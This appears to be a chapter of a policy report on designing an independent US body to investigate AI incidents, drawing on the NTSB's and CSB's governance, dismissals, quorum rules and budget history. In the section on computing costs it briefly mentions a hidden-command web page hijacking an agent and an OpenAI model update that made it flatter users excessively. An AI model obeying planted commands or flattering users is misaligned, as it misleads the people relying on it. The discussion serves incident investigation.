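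| | NTSB | CSB |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five | Five |
| Who appoints them | President, with the Senate's consent | President, with the Senate's consent |
| Term | Five years | Five years |
| When a term ends | Member may stay until a successor arrives | Member leaves |
| Party limit | No more than three from one party | None |
| Expertise | At least three members need technical standing in fields such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering or human factors | All members need it, in similar fields plus toxicology and air pollution regulation |
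| Quorum | Three, by statute | Three, or everyone in office if there are fewer, under the board's own rules |
| Chair | President's choice, with separate Senate consent, for three years | President's choice, with the Senate's consent |
| If the chair leaves | Vice chair steps in | No rule in the statute |
| Grounds for dismissal | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |

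If all the terms ended together, one president could replace the whole board in a year, so drafters usually stagger them. At the NTSB, someone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the previous member's term, which keeps the terms staggered even when members leave early. The CSB gives each new member a full five years, so the terms of members who join together also end together.

The limit per party caps the president's party at three of the NTSB's five seats, but it doesn't require anyone to fill the other two, so a board of three Republicans and no Democrats would comply.

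Independent experts are harder to find in AI than in transport. Most of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a frontier developer, and many own shares in one. Canada's law is a useful model. It requires the members of the Transportation Safety Board to be knowledgeable as a group, so not every member has to be an engineer, and it bars people with a financial interest in the transport business. An AI board could include one former developer employee who has sold their shares, alongside a computer security specialist and an experienced accident investigator from another field.

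The chair is probably the most important appointment, because the chair hires the staff and controls the agenda. A president who can pick a new chair at any time can change a board's direction without dismissing anyone. The NTSB's three-year term for the chair was meant to limit this power.

### The dismissals at the NTSB

On 5 May 2025 the White House personnel office dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the NTSB's vice chair, by email, effective immediately. The email gave no grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, although the statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Brown sued a month later.

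The administration asked the judge to dismiss Brown's case, arguing that the for-cause rule itself was unconstitutional, as Fortune (2025) reported. It didn't try to show that Brown had done anything wrong. In December 2025 Brown added a claim of racial discrimination, as did Robert Primus, whom Trump had fired from another transport board.

Meanwhile the president filled the seat. He nominated John DeLeeuw in January 2026, and DeLeeuw took the oath on 16 March. Brown then filed a second lawsuit, which asked the court to remove DeLeeuw and reinstate Brown, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw*. Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed both suits on 31 October 2026. She held that NTSB members wield executive power, so Congress can't protect them from removal by the president. She also rejected the discrimination claim, finding that Brown's firing was neutral on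 its face.

Brown's term was due to end on 31 December 2026, so even if he had won his lawsuit, he would have returned for only two months. A for-cause rule is therefore weak protection for someone on a short term if it can be enforced only through an ordinary lawsuit. Countries whose courts uphold such rules should add a fast-track appeal.

The White House dismissed a second member, the Republican Todd Inman, in March 2026. This time it gave reasons, including that he had missed more than half of the board's meetings. Inman denied the allegations and called the dismissal "a political hit job", according to Fortune (2026). Missing that many meetings could well count as neglect of duty. A for-cause rule is useful here because it makes the government prove its claim to someone, rather than leaving the public with only an allegation and a denial.

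Inman's departure left three members, the minimum the NTSB needs to act. One resignation or illness in the days before DeLeeuw's arrival would have stopped the board from adopting reports. A few weeks before Inman's dismissal, all four members had signed the letter opposing the ALERT Act. No public evidence connects the letter to the dismissal, but members who can be dismissed at any time may hesitate to sign similar letters.

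### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for an investigator

Friedrich relied on *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, citing his own priorities rather than any fault of hers. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three and struck down the FTC's for-cause rule.

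The majority reasoned that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to one president, that officials who use that power are his assistants, and that he can answer to the voters for what they do only if he can dismiss them. The dissenters replied that the Constitution contains no rule on removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. The majority's reasoning applies to an accident investigator only if investigating accidents is a use of executive power.

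The old answer came from *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Court let Congress protect FTC commissioners from removal because it classed their work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". In August 2025 Democracy Forward (2025), which represents Brown, built on this by arguing that Congress may protect the members of an expert board that has no substantial executive power. The group's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) applied both "quasi" labels to most of the NTSB's work.

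The majority in *Slaughter* rejected those labels. In its view, no power is partly executive, and the 1935 case now allows protected leaders only at an agency with no executive power. This made Brown's argument much harder, because he now had to show that the NTSB has no executive power rather than just a little.

The Court then listed the powers that make the FTC an executive agency. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them in-house, and sues in federal court. A body that only investigates and makes recommendations looks quite different, since it has just one of these powers.

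Parts of the opinion support each side on whether that difference is enough. In the investigator's favour, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier statement that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may simply help Congress to legislate. It also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. Against the investigator, it wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties".

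An investigator needs the power to compel evidence, but that power is also the one most likely to bring its leaders under the president's control. When it enters a data centre, seizes logs or compels an engineer to testify, it is using the law against a private party, even if it only wants to write a report. Without that power, it depends on the company's goodwill, as METR did with OpenAI.

The NTSB was an imperfect test of the question because it does more than investigate. It hears pilots' appeals when the FAA suspends their licences and, like the CSB, writes binding rules on which accidents operators must report. An AI investigator could do without both powers if Congress put the reporting duty in the statute. Its lawyers would then have a better case than Brown's, and another judge would not have to follow Friedrich's ruling. But it would be unwise to design a body that depends on winning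 that case.

The exception the Court made for the Federal Reserve is unlikely to protect an AI investigator. On the same day as its FTC decision, the Court held in a narrow ruling that the administration should have let a Fed official argue her case before dismissing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Fed's special treatment rests on a tradition that goes back to the First Bank of the United States in the 1790s, and an AI investigator has no similar history to rely on.

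A drafter can still put a for-cause removal rule in the bill. In earlier cases the Court struck down the invalid rule and left the rest of the agency intact, so including one carries little risk if the bill states explicitly that the rest of the law should stand without it. Giving the agency powers that are safe only if the courts uphold the rule would be a mistake.

### How the CSB failed from within

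The CSB got into serious trouble while its for-cause rule was still valid, partly because its statute makes the chair the chief executive but doesn't separate running the agency from setting its policy. The first chair, Paul Hill, fought his colleagues over this and stepped down as chair in January 2000. A Justice Department legal opinion that June left day-to-day administration to the chair, and policy and spending priorities to the whole board.

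The same dispute arose under Rafael Moure-Eraso, who became chair in 2010. Other members complained that he shut them out of decisions. One of them, Beth Rosenberg, resigned in 2014 after less than a year and a half and told a House committee that the leadership marginalised people who disagreed with it. Investigators left, and reports were slow. The board took four years to finish its report on a 2010 explosion that killed seven workers at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington.

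The worst moment came on 28 January 2015 in Richmond, California, where residents had come to hear the final report on a 2012 fire at the local Chevron refinery. Late in the evening, Moure-Eraso and one other member outvoted the third, Mark Griffon, to pass a motion that scrapped 18 of the board's internal orders, gave the chair more power and closed three unfinished investigations. Members of both parties in Congress called for Moure-Eraso to go, and he resigned in March, about three months before the end of his term.

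This case is the best argument against strong protection from dismissal. Complaints about the chair had been public for most of a year, and the for-cause rule gave the White House a reason to wait for him to leave. But the rule allowed dismissal for inefficiency, and clearer law on the chair's powers might have prevented the conflict. A bill for an AI investigator should list the decisions that need a vote of the members, including opening and closing an investigation, and let any member put an item on the agenda.

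### Empty seats

The CSB's next crisis came from vacancies rather than a quarrel. Members' terms expired, and the White House, which had repeatedly proposed giving the board no money, was slow to nominate successors. Katherine Lemos became chair in April 2020. Her last colleague left in May, and she was the only member until early 2022. A new president took office in January 2021, but the Senate confirmed no new members until December 2021.

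The CSB's flexible quorum allowed Lemos to adopt a report by one vote to none. This kept the agency working to some extent. It also unintentionally gave the board a single chief, as in the British model, but one who was a political appointee rather than a career official. Unfinished investigations piled up. Lemos resigned in July 2022, within months of two new members arriving, and wrote that the board's recent priorities had eroded her confidence in its focus. Under her successor, Steve Owens, the board had finished 17 overdue investigations by about the end of 2023.

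A fixed quorum would have been worse, because the CSB could not have adopted anything for almost two years. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers, has a fixed quorum of three. It lost that quorum when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, and for most of the year it could not decide cases.

Vacancies can therefore disable a board as surely as dismissals, and they are harder to fight. A dismissal makes news and gives the dismissed member a reason to sue. If a president nominates nobody, or the Senate doesn't vote, few voters will notice that a small agency is two members short, no official has lost a job, and there is no obvious defendant.

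The simplest remedy is to let members stay until a successor arrives, as the NTSB does. A member whose term has expired can be replaced at any time and may become cautious, but this is still better than a vacant seat. The law could also let senior career staff issue a report if the board has had too few members for, say, 90 days. The NTSB already delegates many reports on smaller accidents to its staff.

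### What Congress can still do

Most parliaments can pass a law that allows officials to be removed only for cause and expect the courts to respect it, but Congress now has to find other ways to make interference difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several, including quorum rules and a requirement that more than a simple majority approve a decision. The Senate could then block an agency's decisions by refusing to confirm enough members for a quorum, and the minority party's members could block them by denying the larger majority.

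Those tools make sense for a regulator, where the fear is that a president will use the agency against his enemies. They are mostly wrong for an investigator, because a president who dislikes its work wants it to do nothing. If the quorum is high, he can stop the work by dismissing members until too few remain. An accident investigator should have a low quorum and be able to publish by simple majority.

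#### Names from an outside list

The law could have an outside panel propose candidates, roughly as happens for the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO). For that job, a commission of congressional leaders recommends at least three people, the president nominates someone, and the Senate votes. The president can ignore the list, and a binding list might well be unconstitutional, but a president who passed over everyone on it would have to explain why to the Senate. For an AI investigator, the panel could include the heads of the engineering and science academies and of existing accident investigation bodies, but it should not include frontier developers.

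A list makes it less rewarding for the president to dismiss a critic, because he can't easily appoint a friend instead, but it doesn't prevent the dismissal. A board also helps. US law lets a president install a temporary replacement for many single agency heads, but not for the members of a board that runs an independent agency. If he dismisses a board member, the seat stays empty until the Senate confirms somebody.

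#### Career staff with their own powers

Another approach is to give important decisions to people the president didn't appoint. A career chief investigator could open cases, sign demands for evidence and publish the factual record, while the members would vote on causes and recommendations. If the president then dismissed every member, the investigations would continue, but their conclusions would be delayed.

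This official may now be better protected in American law than a board member. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not restrict the removal of the single head of the consumer finance agency, so a chief inspector whom the president appoints would have no protection either. But older cases let Congress restrict the removal of some lower-ranking officers whom an agency head appoints. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Slaughter* did not decide whether those cases still stand, and it may also affect the tenure of ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, raised the same risk in the ABA Journal. An executive order that Trump signed in January 2025 already aims to make it easier to dismiss career officials who influence policy. Career protection is therefore worth having, but it may not last.

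#### Duties that bind whoever holds the office

Congress could also require the investigator by law to publish the facts of each case within a year, along with any White House instruction to delay or drop the case. A loyalist who took over would have the same duties. The legal basis for such requirements is fairly good. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to prescribe general procedures for agencies.

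An agency can ignore a duty if nobody enforces it. In 1990 Congress told the CSB to write a rule on reporting chemical accidents, but the board still had none in 2019. That year a judge ruled for the campaign groups that had sued the board and gave it a year to issue the rule, which it published in February 2020. So the bill should set a deadline for each duty and give victims' families and the affected states a clear right to sue when the investigator misses it.

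#### A home in Congress

Congress could instead make the investigator part of the legislature, like the GAO. The GAO's head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. The law firm Gibson Dunn's summary of *Slaughter*, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, suggests the ruling may not apply to agencies in the legislative branch, though the majority didn't name those agencies.

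Letting Congress, rather than the president, remove the investigator would probably offer the best protection from a president, but it would limit the investigator's powers. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that the head of the GAO may not execute the laws because Congress can remove him. An AI investigator in the same position could study an incident and publish a report. But if a developer refused to hand over its logs, the investigator might have to ask a congressional committee to subpoena them, and the committee's majority could refuse for political reasons.

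Congress could also put pressure on the investigator through its budget. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half. The proposal failed, but a rule allowing removal of the agency's head only for cause would not have stopped Congress from making the cut.

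## Working out how much money the investigator needs

Even well-protected leaders can't investigate much without staff. A new body has no past budgets to go by, so the drafter has to estimate its budget from the incidents it should investigate. The drafter should also show the calculation, so that if the finance ministry later proposes a cut, the investigator can explain which cases it would have to drop.

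### From cases to a budget

People are the main cost. For each kind of case, multiply the number of cases a year by the investigators on each and by the months each one takes, then divide by 12. This gives the number of full-time investigators, and the rest follows:

*annual budget = investigators × (1 + support staff per investigator) × cost per employee + fixed costs*

Support staff are the lawyers, editors, accountants and IT people who keep the investigators working. Fixed costs, such as laboratories and secure rooms, don't change much with the number of employees. A surge reserve, which is money for a rare, very large investigation, isn't part of the formula because the investigator shouldn't need it in most years.

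Every input in this example for an AI investigator is an assumption.

| Item | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Major cases | 4 a year, 8 investigators each, 12 months | 32 investigators |
| Short cases | 10 a year, 3 investigators each, 4 months | 10 investigators |
| Support staff | 1 for every 2 investigators | 21 people |
| Pay and overheads | 63 employees at $300,000 each | $18.9 million |
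| Forensic computing | Fixed cost | $2 million |
| Secure premises | Fixed cost, on top of ordinary rent | $3 million |
| Annual budget | | $23.9 million |
| Surge reserve | Separate, and not renewed each year unless spent | $10 million |

On these numbers, a major case costs $3.6 million in staff and a short one $450,000. METR's May 2026 study alone documented 44 incidents, so an investigator that can take fourteen cases a year would have to decline most incidents. The CSB, which investigates chemical accidents, already does this. It hears of at least one reportable accident a week, but early in 2024, just after clearing its backlog, it had only two investigations open, according to its *Budget Request FY 2025*.

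### What existing investigators cost

The records of existing bodies can show whether the assumptions are reasonable. The British and Canadian figures below are approximate and date from the early 2020s, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Output in a year | Budget per employee | Budget per case or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB (US transport) | $145m | 421 | 1,300 new US cases | $344,000 | $110,000 |
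| CSB (US chemicals) | $14.4m | Just under 50 | 10 reports | $290,000 | $1.4m |
| TSB (Canadian transport) | About C$35m | About 220 | About 50 reports | C$160,000 | C$700,000 |
| RAIB (British rail) | About £5m | About 45 | About 15 full reports | £110,000 | £330,000 |
| MAIB (British shipping) | About £4m | About 40 | About 20 reports | £100,000 | £200,000 |

The figures in the last column are the least comparable. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, and many of its 1,300 cases are light aircraft crashes that need only a short report. It also helps with about 450 foreign cases a year, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The CSB investigates a few complicated explosions of its choosing. Its ten reports in FY 2023 included old cases that it had already spent money on for several years. But its long-run cost per case is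 similar. Congress gave the CSB about $256 million between FY 1999 and FY 2023, and it sent teams to just over 170 accidents, at about $1.5 million each.

The British branches look cheap partly because their ministry provides services that a separate agency has to buy, so a separate agency with a budget based on theirs will run out of money.

An AI investigator would resemble the CSB more than the NTSB, since it would choose a few difficult cases. The worked example comes to $1.7 million a case, slightly more than the CSB spends. It assumes $300,000 per employee, which matches the CSB's FY 2025 request of $17.4 million for 58 people. The per-employee figure includes rent, travel and contracts as well as pay. Using the NTSB's higher figure per employee would add nearly $3 million to the budget.

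The allowance for support staff looks a little low. In FY 2025 the NTSB had 218 people in its transport investigation offices and 45 in research and engineering, which runs its laboratories. Another 158 people did everything else, which is about six for every ten investigators and engineers. A small agency also needs a finance director and a general counsel, which raises its ratio of support staff, but it can buy some support services from bigger agencies. The CSB budgeted $755,000 for the Treasury to handle its finances, travel and procurement, and $250,000 for the Interior Department to run its payroll and personnel.

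The example also leaves out setup costs. The NTSB asked for a one-time $42 million to move its headquarters, including $30.4 million for design and construction. The full request comes to about $94,000 per employee. At that rate, an office for 63 people would cost nearly $6 million.

### Why an average year is the wrong year to budget for

The number of accidents varies from year to year. If major AI incidents happened independently of one another and averaged four a year, the Poisson distribution (the standard formula for counting random events) would predict six or more in about one year out of five. Six major cases and ten short ones need 58 investigators, but the example budget pays for 42, so the equivalent of two major investigations would remain undone at the end of that year.

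Quiet years don't make up for this. The staff can use them to work through old cases, but they can't investigate future accidents in advance. A body with just enough people for an average year will therefore tend to fall further behind. Some of the CSB's 17 overdue investigations dated from 2016, and in 2022 it had only about 30 employees to finish them.

AI incidents probably cluster more than the formula assumes. Thousands of customers may use the same model, so one flaw can cause incidents in many places within a week. Developers also copy each other's methods, so different models may share a flaw. During the run of AI hacks in 2026, an investigator with a budget for four major cases would have had to choose which hacks to investigate while the evidence was disappearing.

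Extra money in a bad year won't quickly give the investigator more experienced staff, because they take much longer to find than the money does. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy told House appropriators in March 2025 that a new employee needs three to five years of training before taking over a major investigation. She brought a structural engineer, Clint Crookshanks, who had worked on the Boeing door plug that blew out over Oregon in 2024. He had 20 other cases and one backup, according to the hearing record (House Committee on Appropriations, *Departments of Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development, and Related Agencies Appropriations*, 2026).

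The NTSB's recent history also shows that a bigger budget doesn't guarantee more staff. Congress raised its appropriation from $140 million in FY 2024 to $145 million in FY 2025, but the board shrank from a peak of 445 employees to 412 by 1 June 2025. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) attributed the decline to retirements, other departures and a government-wide hiring freeze. By the end of September the board still had only 416 employees. Homendy had said in March that full staffing meant 485 to 500 people, and that she was seeking $156 million for FY 2026. Two months later the board officially requested $145 million, saying it shouldn't ask for money it might not manage to spend.

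The administration had exempted the board's investigators from the freeze, but at the time of the hearing the exemption didn't cover most support staff. Homendy told the committee that she couldn't do without the people who handled finance, computers and hiring. A bill for an AI investigator should exempt the whole body from hiring freezes, since a president can otherwise shrink it without cutting its appropriation.

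The budget should also pay for some spare capacity. One extra team of eight, with its share of support staff, would add $3.6 million a year to the example. In a quiet year the team could study patterns across smaller incidents, check whether companies had acted on earlier recommendations and train new colleagues. Without spare capacity, the investigator would have to start training extra staff after a disaster. Legislators may see this as paying people to wait, but fire brigades work the same way.

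### Paying for the very large case

Some investigations are too expensive for any sensible annual budget. TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard, and the NTSB had to recover a Boeing 747 from the sea and reassemble much of it. The board was already overstretched and had asked Congress for more staff seven weeks earlier because of a rise in major accidents, as a letter in a U.S. Senate committee report shows.

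Aviation Week's *Split the Bill* reported that the Flight 800 investigation cost more than $100,000 a day and soon passed $2 million, and that this and the ValuJet crash in May were eroding the NTSB's emergency reserve. The board came to expect a bill of $27 million. Its chairman, Jim Hall, later said the total could reach $100 million, including the pay of NTSB and FBI investigators, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Flight 800 Probe Could Cost $100 Million*.

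Federal law gives the NTSB a $2 million emergency fund, according to Counsel Stack's *49 U.S.C. § 1118 (Authorization of appropriations)*. The money doesn't expire at the end of the fiscal year, and the board decides when to spend it but must report the spending to Congress. These rules are sensible, but the amount is much less so, because at the TWA rate it would last under three weeks.

Congress can add to an agency's budget during the year through a supplemental appropriation. In 2000 it gave the NTSB $19.7 million to investigate the crashes of EgyptAir Flight 990 and Alaska Airlines Flight 261 (Aviation Week, *NTSB Gets $20 Million For EgyptAir, Alaska Investigations*). The sum was generous, but the bill cleared Congress on 30 June, eight months after the first crash and five months after the second. An AI investigator can't wait that long to rent a computing cluster. It would also have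 to ask for money just when the companies and departments under investigation had the most reason to lobby against it.

#### East Palestine and the Baltimore bridge

Without a supplemental, a major investigation can take well over a year, as two recent cases show. In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The board held its final meeting on the case in June 2024, almost 17 months later, according to NTSB (2024). In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and knocked down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six construction workers. That investigation took nearly 20 months, FOX 10 Phoenix reported.

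The Baltimore investigation took a lot of labour. A team spent about a month on the ship, where Hyundai's experts helped it examine the electrical system down to individual components. Other investigators calculated the bridge's risk of collapse from a ship collision, which the state had never done, and found that it was almost 30 times the accepted threshold for critical bridges. They had to collect the data themselves, and they finished in six months, though such work usually takes about a year.

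The NTSB apparently paid for both cases from its ordinary budget. Its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* puts the emergency fund at $1,997,884, almost the full amount set by law. The accounts for FY 2024, which cover the first six months of the bridge case, show no spending from the fund, to the nearest million dollars. The board could cover the work from its ordinary budget because it had several hundred salaried employees it could reassign, and because its appropriation had risen by almost $11 million that year.

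Absorbing a big case like the bridge in this way takes engineers off their other cases, and the public sees only that those reports arrive late. A body of 63 people could absorb much less. If one enormous incident took 25 of its 42 investigators for a year, it would have to stop most of its other work. The savings would also be small compared with the damage. Rebuilding the bridge may cost $5.2 billion, according to ENR's *MDTA Says Key Bridge Rebuild Could Cost $5.2B*, enough to run the NTSB for more than 35 years.

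#### How to set up the reserve

The CSB's emergency fund is an example to avoid. Congress provided about $840,000 in FY 2004 and FY 2005 to cover swings in the cost of investigations. Some twenty years later, the board had spent none of it, despite the backlog. The money would have paid for about three employees for a year, so it could hardly have made much difference. The White House's FY 2026 budget request proposed spending the $844,145 on closing the agency, according to Mondaq's *President's FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC*.

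An AI investigator's reserve should be large enough to pay for one exceptional case. Ten million dollars may be enough, but that figure is a guess. It is roughly what Congress provided for each of the two air crashes in 2000. Prices have nearly doubled since then, but an AI investigator wouldn't have to pay to raise wreckage from the seabed.

The NTSB's rules are a good basis for the rest. The money should never expire, and the investigator should be able to spend it first and report afterwards. The law should also refill the reserve automatically and limit it to investigations, so that no president can spend it on closing the agency unless Congress changes the law. The reserve should pay for things the investigator can buy quickly, such as computing, outside laboratories, translators and lawyers. It can't replace the spare team, because trained accident investigators aren't available for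 short-term hire.

### Computing, logs and model weights

The only real figure for the cost of investigating a frontier AI incident comes from the Hugging Face hack, where the outside investigators used an estimated $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. Four major cases on that scale would use $1.6 million of the $2 million in the example, leaving little for the ten short cases and almost nothing for experiments.

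The computing a case needs depends on which causes the investigators want to test. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a web page with hidden commands that hijack the agent. Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. To tell these apart, investigators need records of what the agent did, documents about the system, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used.

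Contextual causes are often cheap to check. If the logs contain the malicious web page, an investigator can show it to the agent again, with and without the hidden commands, and compare the results. System factors can cost far more to check. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company suspected that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions of the model. If the developer hasn't kept them, somebody has to train them again, and one full training run of a frontier model can cost more than the investigator's annual budget.

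Storing the evidence from an incident costs much less than recreating the incident. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A trillion of them, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which costs perhaps $50 a month to store. Running the model is more expensive because the weights have to fit in the memory of specialised chips. If one copy needed 16 chips, at an assumed $3 an hour each, it would cost about $35,000 a month to run. Recreating an incident with hundreds of agents would require running many copies at once.

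The public would pay least if the law required developers to preserve the logs, weights and intermediate versions of their models, and to run the models on their own machines under the investigator's direction. This would also reduce the need for a government building secure enough to hold very valuable trade secrets. But the developer would control the equipment used to test its own model, so the investigator needs enough money to repeat the most important tests elsewhere. If the investigator has to pay for all the reruns, $2 million is far too little.

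### Paying the specialists

Accident investigators have always earned less than they could in industry. Homendy told the appropriators that her staff "could go anywhere and make millions of dollars," and pleaded with her staff not to leave. The gap is extreme in AI, where a senior researcher at a frontier developer can earn over $1 million a year including shares, while the ordinary US federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000.

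Not everyone on the team has to come from that market. The investigator can hire the interviewers, lawyers, security analysts and editors in the example at roughly normal public pay. But a few people have to understand model training well enough to notice when a company's explanation doesn't make sense. If 15 specialists cost $800,000 each instead of $300,000, the budget rises by $7.5 million, to about $31 million.

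A special pay scale is the most straightforward way to hire specialists. American bank regulators already set their own pay, above the general scale, because they compete with banks for staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for the industry. A scale that reached $800,000 would be hard to defend in Congress, since the president earns $400,000. It could also annoy the experienced investigator who leads the case and earns a third as much as a specialist on the team.

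Secondments are cheaper. US law already lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years at a time, and the two employers can share the salary. Two years is about right for one major case. The drawback is that people leave just as they become good at the work, and someone seconded from a frontier developer would also have a serious conflict of interest.

Under a retainer, the investigator pays a university group each year to keep some experts available at short notice, which suits an uneven caseload. Five retainers at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, little more than one full-time specialist at the top rate. However, the experts would lack practice in investigating. Many academic groups also depend on developers for grants or computing credits, so the contract should require groups to declare any such support.

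Drafters should also check the appropriation for limits on consultants' pay. The wording proposed for the NTSB caps an individual consultant's pay at the daily rate for a GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. A similar cap would rule out most of the people an AI investigator might need to call in an emergency.

It seems best to hire about five permanent specialists at the higher rate and keep outside experts on retainer for the rest. That would cost $3.5 million more than the example, instead of $7.5 million more. The permanent specialists are worth the money because somebody has to direct the outside experts and judge their work, particularly in the first days of a case.

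### How far the total can move

The length of a major investigation affects the budget as much as pay does. The example assumes 12 months, but the East Palestine investigation took almost 17, Baltimore nearly 20, and the CSB's Texas City investigation two years. AI investigators don't have wreckage to search, but disputes over access to data may delay them.

| Change to the example | Investigators | All staff | Annual budget |
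|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 63 | $23.9m |
| Each employee costs as much as at the NTSB | 42 | 63 | $26.7m |
| One spare team of eight | 50 | 75 | $27.5m |
| Major cases take 18 months | 58 | 87 | $31.1m |
| 15 specialists cost $800,000 each | 42 | 63 | $31.4m |
| Spare team, 18-month cases and 15 specialists together | 66 | 99 | $42.2m |

With a spare team, 18-month cases and the cheaper mixture of specialists and retainers, the budget comes to about $38 million, which is more realistic for four major cases a year than $24 million. A legislature that can provide only $24 million should expect two or three major investigations a year, and the investigator should say so at the start, before unfinished cases pile up.

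## Annual budgets voted by a legislature, and the fight over the Chemical Safety Board

Most accident investigators have to ask a legislature for their budget every year. The best record of what can go wrong is in the United States, where the White House has tried six times since 2017 to close the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) by giving it no money.

### From request to appropriation

A federal agency starts asking for money more than a year before it can spend it. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, agencies drafted their requests in the summer of 2025. Agencies send their requests to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that assembles the president's budget. OMB usually replies in late November with the amount the president intends to propose. The agency can appeal, but once the president has decided, OMB expects agency officials to defend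 his figure in public, even if they had asked for more.

The president's budget is due in Congress in early February but often arrives months late, and Congress can ignore it. The appropriations committees of the House and Senate divide the available money among 12 bills, and a subcommittee in each chamber writes each bill. The CSB's money is in the Interior bill, where it competes with national parks, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and health care for Native Americans.

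A small investigator can lose much of its budget at this stage even if no one on the committee is hostile to it. In July 2025 the House bill cut the CSB's funding from $14.4 million to $8.235 million. Chemical Facility Security News (2025), a blog that follows chemical regulation, found no negative comments about the board and attributed the cut to a general effort to reduce spending.

Legislators can also attach conditions to the money. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention funds to promote gun control, and the agency largely stopped funding research on gun violence for two decades. A similar condition about military AI systems could keep an AI investigator from examining them, even if its budget weren't cut.

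The two chambers then negotiate a single text, pass it and send it to the president. Congress last finished all its spending bills on time in 1996. When Congress is late, it usually passes a stopgap law, called a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's rate and normally forbids new projects. An investigator funded this way has to pay this year's rent and salaries from roughly last year's budget. If Congress can't agree on a stopgap either, most of the investigator's staff have to stop work. FY 2026 began with a 43-day shutdown, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*.

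An agency can lose money even after the president has signed its funding bill. The Office of Management and Budget releases appropriations in instalments, and the president can ask Congress to cancel what remains. In August 2025 he asked it to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to answer. The Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion of it. An investigator whose money expires every 30 September could lose funding in the same way.

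### Sending Congress the investigator's own figure

Congress ordinarily sees only the amount the president proposes for an agency. Under a concurrent budget submission rule, the agency sends its own request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so legislators can see what OMB cut. The NTSB has had this rule since the Independent Safety Board Act, and it is now in 49 U.S.C. 1113(c). No other part of the government may require the NTSB to get its approval before sending the request to Congress. The CSB's statute has a nearly identical rule, at 42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6)(R).

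The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* has only two paragraphs and no estimate of staff or cases, although in theory the board can answer each proposal to close it with an estimate of what its work would cost. One paragraph describes what the board does, and the other gives the president's proposal of $0 as part of plans to "streamline functions across government". The page still carries the footer of the FY 2026 request. Two years earlier, the board had asked for $17.4 million and explained how it would spend it.

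The rule is weak because its wording only requires the board to copy Congress on whatever it sends to the White House, not to work out what it needs. It also doesn't help when an agency lowers its own request, as the NTSB did for FY 2026. The Justice Department has argued since 1982 that such rules interfere with the president's control of the executive branch, and board members he can dismiss at will may not want to challenge that argument.

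A bill for an AI investigator should therefore require an estimate of how many investigations it could complete, as well as a copy of its budget request. A career official would publish the estimate by a fixed date each year, with figures for last year's budget, the president's proposed budget and full staffing. A president could still propose no funding, but Congress would know which cases would be dropped as a result.

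### A board created without money

Congress created the CSB in November 1990, in amendments to the Clean Air Act, but the board did not open for more than seven years because it had no money to operate. In 1995 the Clinton administration decided not to open the board and had the EPA and OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, investigate major chemical accidents together. Congress voted $4 million for the CSB for FY 1998, and it began work in January 1998.

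Closing an agency through its budget is easier than repealing the law that created it, because the law stays in force until Congress changes it, while the money runs out unless Congress renews it. For most of the 1990s, the CSB had all its legal duties but no funding to carry them out, and a zero appropriation would return it to that position.

President Trump proposed closing the board in all four budgets of his first term, and again for FY 2026 and FY 2027. Congress has funded it every year so far, including when Republicans controlled both chambers. The amounts in the table are in 2025 prices, converted using the consumer price index and an assumed 3% rise in prices in 2026.

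| Fiscal year | White House proposed | Congress enacted | In 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Closing the board | $11.0m | $14.1m |
| 2019 | Closing the board | $12.0m | $15.1m |
| 2020 | Closing the board | $12.0m | $14.9m |
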